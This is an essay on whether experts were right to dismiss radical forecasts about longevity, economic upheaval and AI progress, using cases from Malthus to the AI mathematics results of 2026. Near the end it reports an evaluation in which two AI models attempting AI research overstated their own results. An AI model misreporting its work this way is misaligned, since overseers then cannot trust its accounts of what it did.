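That same year *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve learned debate. The judges included the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 2006 they decided that none of the three qualifying entries had succeeded, although the magazine paid half the money to the team that had argued best. The judges regarded SENS as a set of untested ideas that some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt, and they did not endorse it.

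The judges' decision is consistent with the specialists' forecast, because an idea can deserve debate and still be very unlikely to work soon. One of de Grey's seven repairs was removing worn-out cells, and in 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that doing this in middle-aged mice lengthened their median lifespan by about a quarter. This is much less than de Grey promised, and nobody has made an old person young again. Because his timetable depended on funding, supporters can blame any delay on a lack of money. The specialists have been right so far, but it is too early to say events have vindicated them.

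A forecast with a firm date is much easier to judge. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He started from the claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Dan Luu, a software engineer who has scored the records of well-known futurists, found that the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The forecast failed, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

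### The missing denominator

Like the famous mistakes about flight and continental drift, these cases cannot show how often experts are wrong to dismiss a radical claim. Wegener is much better remembered than Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters, who reported in the 1920s that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium at room temperature, and later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air. A list of vindicated outsiders includes only the wrongful dismissals that people noticed, and calculating a rate also requires the total number of dismissals.

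To find out how often experts are right to dismiss radical claims, someone would have to list all the claims that a field dismissed over some period, including the forgotten ones, and check how many were true. No one seems to have done this. Glänzel's finding that ignored discoveries are rare comes fairly close, but it covers scientific papers, not forecasts.

Luu offers a different kind of evidence by scoring how often people who make bold forecasts turn out to be right. To avoid choosing the targets himself, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions that were old and specific enough to judge. He scored them as written, so a prediction that came true several years late counted as wrong. For comparison, he added some people he remembered as good predictors.

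| Forecaster | What Luu considered | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | A list of his predictions on Wikipedia | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | About half of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004, mostly about software | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Caplan's own record of his public bets | 100% (23 of 23) |

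Luu concludes that the futurists did badly because they applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. Yegge, by contrast, knew his subject well. But expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, had excellent information about the computer industry and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

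The percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86%, counting predictions off by a year or two as essentially correct. Karnofsky judged Kurzweil's record to be between mediocre and fine, partly because 12% of volunteers' ratings of his predictions for 2019 were "true". Luu objects that this figure pools ratings from people who skipped different questions. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out closest to "true".

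Luu's method has weaknesses too. One person did most of the scoring, and he chose the good predictors because he already thought they were good. Most of the futurists gave no probabilities, so a confident mistake and a failed long shot get the same score. The scores also don't measure how well experts judge other people's forecasts. Kaku called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous" and was mostly right, but his own predictions did even worse.

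Still, the results are a good reason to start out skeptical of a famous futurist's bold claims. Someone who rejected all 59 of Kurzweil's scored predictions would have been right 93% of the time. The four he got right tended to be unexciting, such as the forecast that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019, so someone who rejected only the bold ones would have been right even more often.

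### Right 95% of the time

According to Luu, Caplan earned his perfect record mostly by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and then betting against it. This is a good way to win bets, but it will never identify a major change until the change is already very likely.

A field can be right about most of the claims it dismisses and still lose more than it saves. Suppose that over fifty years a field dismisses 100 radical claims without checking them, and 95 are false. Checking each claim properly would have cost $10 million, about what Google spent on cold fusion. If the field had pursued the five true claims, four would have been worth $100 million each, and the fifth, a discovery on the scale of nuclear energy, would have been worth $100 billion. The field saves $1 billion on checks and loses $100.4 billion in benefits.

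The field was right in 95% of its dismissals, but it may still have dismissed most of the radical claims that proved true. If it accepted only one such claim during those fifty years, it dismissed five out of six.

Experts still need not investigate everyone who promises an enormous benefit, because anyone can make such a promise. Spending $10 million to check a claim that would be worth $100 billion is justified only if the claim has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. Physicists had good reason to think that cold fusion was very unlikely, but cheap and nearly unlimited energy would have been worth far more than $100 billion, and the experiment was quick to try. The 1989 panel estimated that American laboratories had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion by November, which was reasonable for finding out whether it worked.

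## How have economists fared when they rejected predictions of upheaval?

Economists have been rejecting predictions of upheaval since at least 1798, when Thomas Malthus wrote his essay on population against two writers who expected endless progress. Malthus was wrong, but economists did much better in the 1960s and 1970s, when most of them denied that computers were about to end work or that the world economy was heading for collapse. In 2005 several of the most eminent economists dismissed a warning about banks, and a financial crisis began two years later. Whether this record supports today's skeptics depends on why the correct dismissals were correct.

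### Automation in the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of 26 academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The group argued that computers and self-regulating machines could together produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, yet unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or more. The committee expected productivity to rise faster and thought private employers might soon create no significant number of new jobs. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

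That August Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which gave a different explanation in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labor force together, after allowing for any fall in working hours. The commission put productivity growth at 2.8% a year and expected the labor force to grow by 1.9%, while hours were falling by about 0.3%. The economy therefore needed to grow by

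2.8% + 1.9% − 0.3% = 4.4% a year

Output grew by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960, growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%. On this account, weak demand had kept people out of work.

The commission also had evidence against the idea that machines were leaving less educated workers behind. If that were true, a boom should have done little for those workers. But during the 1965 boom, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

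Other critics of the memorandum examined the use of computers and their effect on jobs. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found that only 14 could use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those were already highly mechanized. The essay also cited a survey of 1.3 million federal employees, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years. At most 2% of those displaced had lost their jobs.

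Unemployment kept falling, from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Vietnam War was creating jobs and the memorandum had warned that military spending was hiding the problem. Productivity is a better test, because its growth should have sped up if machines were replacing workers ever faster. The Yale economist William Nordhaus showed in *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (1972) that productivity growth had instead slowed, from 2.5% a year in 1955–65 to 1.9% in 1965–71.

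The memorandum underrated the economists' point that spending could create new jobs as machines removed old ones. But this works only if people can still do some jobs better or more cheaply than machines. The economist Wassily Leontief made this objection when he reviewed the commission's report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966. The United States had about 20 million working horses in 1910. Leontief imagined a commission on horse employment in 1907, which would have found the number of jobs and the supply of oats per horse both rising, and might have recommended more spending to keep them rising. After the tractor arrived, output per horse soared as horses lost their jobs, and no amount of spending could have saved those jobs.

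Leontief thought a democracy would never let this happen to people, but he also thought nobody could have told from the commission's reasoning if it were about to happen. He warned about automation again in 1982, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). About 100 million Americans had jobs then, and about 160 million did by the early 2020s. Leontief had found a real gap in the commission's argument, but the gap made no difference to the outcome over the next half century.

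### The limits to growth

The MIT engineer Jay Forrester published a computer model of the world in *World Dynamics* (1971). Dennis and Donella Meadows and their colleagues built a larger one for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), written for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. Both models linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden decline in population and industry.

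Nordhaus published a fierce critique of Forrester's model in 1973 and explained it the next year in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). He said the model made population grow faster as people got richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. It also had no technological progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5 to 3% a year for a century. And it had no prices, so when a metal ran short, nobody in the model used less of it, recycled it or looked for a substitute.

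Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equations by comparing one of them, with everything else held constant, with real data in which everything was changing. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates roughly matched the real ones, according to Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), a strongly partisan defense of his work. This seems a fair answer about population, but it doesn't address the model's lack of technology and prices.

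Two decades later, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, calculated how much technological progress it would take to avoid decline. Suppose land and natural resources each account for a tenth of production, population grows by 1% a year, the amount of land is fixed, and resource use shrinks by 0.5% a year as deposits run down. Output per person still rises if technology improves by more than

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

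The first term is the loss from spreading land and resources over more people, and the second is the loss from using up the resources. Technology in rich countries had been improving by 1 to 2% a year, several times the rate needed to offset both losses.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Below one, scarce land and resources limit output, and growth eventually stops unless technology reduces the need for them specifically. Nordhaus therefore conceded that economists would have gone too far by calling collapse impossible. Many of today's arguments against explosive growth also depend on the elasticity of substitution, but they require substitution to be hard, whereas Forrester's critics needed it to be easy. Both could be right, because replacing copper differs from replacing a nurse, but each argument needs data to support it.

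Nordhaus looked for signs of scarcity in prices. Relative to wages, coal and oil prices fell by at least 80% between 1880 and 1970, then stopped falling. Standing timber became more expensive. He estimated that limited resources and pollution would together reduce annual world growth by about 0.3 percentage points until 2050, a noticeable slowdown but far from a collapse.

In the main scenario of *Beyond the Limits*, the modelers' 1992 sequel, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades, but it actually rose. The modelers presented such runs as scenarios, not predictions, but their 1972 book also said that growth would "certainly stop within the next century". The economists have been right for fifty years, but that deadline is 2072, so they could still turn out to be wrong.

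Nordhaus said in 1974 that prices protect resources someone owns, such as coal and copper, but had failed to protect the atmosphere. He later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

### The bet on metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages end on their own, because high prices reward anyone who finds more of a material or a way to do without it. In 1980 they bet on the prices of five metals chosen by Ehrlich and two colleagues (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), starting with $200 worth of each. If the same metals cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

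The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

Industries did find substitutes, as Simon expected. Drink makers, for example, had been switching from tinned steel to aluminum, and telephone companies began to replace copper wire with glass fiber. But he was also lucky in the timing of the bet. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of rising prices, a deep recession followed, and a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Paul Sabin's history *The Bet* (2013) reports that economists later tested the wager over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the time.

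This need not contradict Nordhaus's finding that copper, iron ore, lead and zinc had become cheaper by 1.6 to 2.4% a year over the previous century. He compared metals with wages, while the bet compared them with consumer prices. Suppose wages rise 2% a year faster than consumer prices, and a metal's price keeps up with consumer prices. After ten years an hour's work buys 22% more of the metal, but a bet on Simon's terms has even odds. Simon could have been right that metals were becoming easier to afford and still have lost. Any ten-year bet, including Moll and Imas's on growth through 2033, tests only one period, and the choice of measure can decide who wins.

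### The stationary state

Nordhaus called the *Limits to Growth* school "the new Malthusians", but the original Malthusians were economists. Malthus aimed his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) at William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that reason and science would improve human life without limit. He argued that every 25 years an unchecked population doubles, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount. After 75 years the population would be eight times as large but food production only four times as large, so hunger, disease or late marriage would have to limit the population long before then.

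David Ricardo turned this into a theory of how growth ends. As population grows, farmers have to cultivate worse land, food becomes more expensive, and employers must pay higher wages to keep workers alive. Profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest, and the economy reaches what economists later called the stationary state. John Stuart Mill still thought it unavoidable in 1848, though he was inclined to welcome it. Income per person in Britain is now about ten times what it was when he wrote.

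These economists knew about machinery. Ricardo wrote that better machines and farming methods repeatedly stopped profits from falling, but he thought they only delayed an eventual decline. All three underestimated how long and how fast improvement could continue, even as the industrial economy grew around them.

They also expected people to have more children whenever they could afford to. This was roughly true for most of history, and British birth rates did not fall for good until late in the nineteenth century. But the French had already begun having smaller families before 1800. Condorcet had even identified the mechanism in his radical forecast, predicting that people would one day choose to have fewer children. Malthus rejected the idea and extrapolated from the past.

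### Kurzweil's growth forecast

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil predicted that information technology would soon lift US growth above 3.5% a year, the rate he said policymakers considered safe. He also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived". *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) checks these forecasts against the record from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the worst since the 1930s.

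Kurzweil's later explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital products. He cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States in a year when its users spent time on it worth $230 billion at the minimum wage. He has a point, since people do value free services, but the 2001 forecast was about officially measured GDP growth, and it was wrong. The estimate also generously values every hour of scrolling as highly as an hour of minimum-wage work.

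Economists who expected ordinary growth made more accurate forecasts than Kurzweil, mainly by extrapolating past trends, but they were also too optimistic. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office expected growth of about 3% a year over the next decade, but actual growth was below 2%. Not every economist rejected Kurzweil's ideas. Arnold Kling wrote in the 2000s that growth could make America's debts look like "a molehill by 2040".

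### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for a conference celebrating Alan Greenspan's long career as head of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper in which he suggested that new financial products might have made the world riskier because of how investment managers were paid.

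Suppose a manager sells insurance against a rare disaster. The premiums earn 2% a year, but each year there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would wipe out 60% of the fund. On average the strategy loses about 1% a year. Yet there is a 60% chance of ten years without a disaster, during which the manager looks skilled and collects bonuses. Rajan worried that many managers were taking such hidden risks at once. He pointed out that banks had kept some of the risk themselves, and that lending between them could freeze if they took losses and stopped trusting one another.

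The audience was mostly hostile to Rajan's paper. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, argued that new financial products made the financial system safer by spreading risk to investors who could bear it. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided and compared modern finance to modern transport, which occasionally produces terrible crashes but leaves people much better off. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, was one of the few who defended Rajan.

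Banks began to stop lending to one another in August 2007. In the recession that followed, US output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

Rajan said that the chance of a meltdown had grown but was probably still small. He did not predict a crash in 2007 or 2008, so a critic could have agreed with him and still expected the next few years to be calm. The critics were wrong to deny that the danger had grown. They thought the spreading of risk had made the financial system safer, and years of calm seemed to confirm this. But Rajan had looked at measures of how close large banks were to failure and found little sign that the banks had become safer.

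### Does the record show when to distrust economists?

Each of these dismissals depended on some condition that economists took more or less for granted:

| Dispute | What the economists' case required | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1964 | People can still do some work better or more cheaply than machines | Yes |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Technology and substitution outpace the depletion of resources | So far |
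| Metals bet, 1980 | High prices bring new supplies and substitutes within ten years | Yes, with luck |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Better computers do not speed up the whole economy | Yes |
| Stationary state, 1798–1848 | Richer people have more children, and improvements only delay decline | No |
| Rajan, 2005 | Investors who can bear the risk are the ones holding it | No |

A critic could make a strong case from this list that economists do well when the economy adjusts to shocks as it did before, and badly when the way it adjusts has changed. Malthus understood farming societies but not the industrial one replacing them. The audience at Jackson Hole understood the banks of an earlier period. AI that could do every job would be a change of this kind, because it would remove the condition in the first row of the table. Economists' success in the 1960s would then be very weak evidence against upheaval,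 since displaced workers, like Leontief's horses, would have no other jobs to move to.

The argument is right about the first row, but it has a serious problem as a general rule, because people usually decide that the economy had changed after they learn that the economists were wrong. The 1964 memorandum announced that "a new era of production has begun", and Kurzweil thought that computers had changed how fast the economy could grow. If these forecasts had come true, they would now be standard examples of economists missing such a change. To use the rule in advance, people would have to tell real changes from imagined ones, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

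Six cases are also too few to establish a pattern, especially when people remember them because their outcomes were so clear. Even if they were a random sample, four successes in six would be consistent with economists being right anywhere from 22% to 96% of the time. In October 1929, days before the crash, the economist Irving Fisher said that stock prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Including that case would lower the success rate to four in seven.

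Economists have also been on both sides of these disputes. The economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner signed the 1964 memorandum, although Myrdal had reservations. Only two of the fourteen members of the commission that answered it were economists. Rajan was also a prominent economist, so his case shows economists ignoring a colleague who had better evidence.

The conditions in the table are more useful than the score, because people could partly check them at the time. The 1966 commission checked whether less educated workers were finding jobs, and they were. Malthus could have paid more attention to French families, and the economists at Jackson Hole could have asked who was holding the risk.

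## How have dismissals of AI forecasts turned out so far?

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and skeptics have disputed those predictions for nearly as long. Doubts about what AI could do were mostly right for half a century but have held up badly since about 2020. Doubts that AI would quickly change the economy have not been wrong yet.

### Simon, Dreyfus and Lighthill

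In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years and would write music that critics admired. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1960, and again in a 1965 book, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do".

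Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their sources and found that people usually quote Simon's out of context. In the sentence after the quoted one, Simon turned from technology to economics. He expected people to keep an advantage over machines in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services where customers need to deal with a person face to face. His technological forecast was wrong by more than forty years, but his guess about which jobs would last is close to what Moll and Imas expect today.

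Other pioneers were just as hopeful. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. This is the most notorious quotation, but it may be false, since Minsky vehemently denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

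The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early critique, a 1965 report titled "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". AI programs then followed explicit rules written by programmers. Dreyfus argued that people recognize patterns and understand language without following such rules, so a program's success on simple puzzles was not evidence that it could be extended to harder problems. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it.

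Dreyfus overstated his case. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his argument covered only computers programmed with explicit rules. Today's language models run on digital computers but learn from examples. Like Rutherford's calculation about nuclear energy, his critique was correct about only one method.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was more careful. He said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one whose individual components have no easily described function. This fairly describes the neural networks that now do both. Shannon also thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

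In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government. One of his main objections was that programs that solve problems by searching through possibilities run into a combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, a program looking four turns ahead has to consider 810,000 sequences, and one looking eight turns ahead, 656 billion. Methods that solved small puzzles therefore failed on real problems. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers also accepted that human-level AI would be much harder than they had thought.

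After Lighthill's report, Britain ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Within about ten years, companies were making money from expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. By 1986, one that helped configure computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Britain had restored the funding by then. Lighthill was right that general intelligence was distant, but AI became commercially useful much sooner than the cuts implied.

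*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's critique, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and poor at judging when AI would arrive. This counts against confident skeptics too. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had failed.

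### When caution stopped working

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the answers and found no bias in either direction. The scientists had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about another six.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different scientists, and this group's forecasts were far worse. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than they expected and none later. The scientists had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. They also expected that AI wouldn't play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027,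 although it had reached that level in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many of the scientists simply answered "five or ten years" when asked about any task that sounded moderately hard, rather than really forecasting. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. People who answer this way seem sensible while progress is slow, but they are wrong about many things at once when it speeds up.

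### The 2022 tournament

The best test of skepticism about AI's capabilities comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Exchanging explanations did little to bring the two groups' views on AI together.

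The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them asked how well AI would do on tests of contest mathematics (MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The forecasters had given the actual results these probabilities:

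| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a good forecaster calls 10% likely should happen about one time in ten, and all four of these happened. However, the four results are not independent, because better language models improved all of them. It is therefore more accurate to count one large mistake by the superforecasters about the speed of progress than four separate ones.

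The experts also thought all four results unlikely, but their forecasts were more accurate. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Based on that result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favor the experts as the better guide to AI progress by odds of almost four to one.

The forecasters were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not biased against technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters'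 estimates of long-run risk, so the AI results don't show whose view of 2100 is right.

The forecasters had warning before these misses. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier group of forecasters had already underestimated progress on two of the same tests, with the true scores far into the upper tail of their predictions.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn revenue at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of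 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

By Todd's account, the superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan, who by Luu's count had won all 23 of his settled bets, gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his midterms by January 30, 2029.

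Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and perhaps a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his published answers, but *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam he had written. He declined to concede because he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck.

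Caplan used the wrong reference class. Even if 95% of new technologies disappoint their promoters, that figure mostly describes their usefulness, not how fast their performance on a test improves. When he made the bet, language models were improving quickly at tasks like economics exams.

He changed his mind about what AI could do, but not about how quickly it would affect the economy. In a later bet with Karnofsky, he maintained that AI, like electricity or the internet, would take decades to have its full effect.

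### Radiologists and driverless cars

Some of the enthusiasts' mistakes came from expecting one capability to replace a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton said that year he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

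Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and performing procedures. Suppose reading images takes 40% of the working day and AI halves that time. The same radiologist can then handle 25% more patients. If faster and cheaper scans lead doctors to order 25% more of them, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Skeptics who doubted that AI would reduce the number of radiology jobs could therefore be right even if the software reads many kinds of scan very well, which other skeptics doubted.

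Forecasts of driverless cars, by contrast, failed because the technology itself came late. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The same year, Ford promised to build cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. Neither happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week, though only in a few cities.

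Rare mistakes caused much of the delay. A car that makes one dangerous error every 100,000 miles would look perfect in a demonstration, and most owners would drive it for years without noticing a problem. But a company with 10,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have ten dangerous errors every day. Many physical jobs have the same difficulty. For example, a hospital couldn't use a robot that drops one patient in a thousand.

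Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, so skeptics were right to doubt the dates, but those who thought the cars would never work were wrong. Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He was too optimistic about radiology, and in 2023 he said he no longer believed his earlier view that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

### AI's abilities at the end of 2026

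Mathematics has produced the largest surprises. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median AI scientist expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066. In 2022 the median answer was 2037. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open question, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

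In September 2026 OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

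AI then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies that a known formula for estimating the number of primes below any number *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to about 1.1 million.

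The first step was a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts a looser limit on the error. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved it by October, and human experts had worked through the argument. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model, as quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026).

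Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result.

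The proof involved human guidance as well as AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI's models produced most of their October results from a single prompt. The proof is very hard to learn from because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

AI has also caught up with people at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results from contests on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's comparison for the summer of 2026 ended in a statistical tie. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to the news agency AFP.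 The contest is open to both people and AI, and no AI had won it before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test against superforecasters, who thought rapid AI progress very unlikely in 2022.

These results refute many specific dismissals, but they do not show that AI can do everything. A computer can check a formal proof reliably, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and learn which ones work. Few jobs offer feedback this clear and easy to get.

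AI still did poorly in a test of its ability to do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

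This test matters for growth because growth can accelerate without limit only if AI can improve technology, including AI itself. But the test covers only one problem, and the record of forecasts since 2022 is a good reason not to assume that a failure in October will last. Doubts about AI's capabilities in 2026 are better supported for open-ended research and physical work than for mathematics or exams.

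Some prominent people have publicly revised their views. Besides Caplan and Hinton, Todd now says his own forecasts were too slow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in November 2026 that, largely because of the progress in mathematics, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. These people changed their minds about what AI will be able to do, and none did so in response to economic data, because those data have changed much less.

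### The economic record

Four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence on AI's economic effects so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI's effect on total US productivity appears small. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly because of changes that began before generative AI spread. Effects on employment also appear small and mixed, with some signs of change for early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

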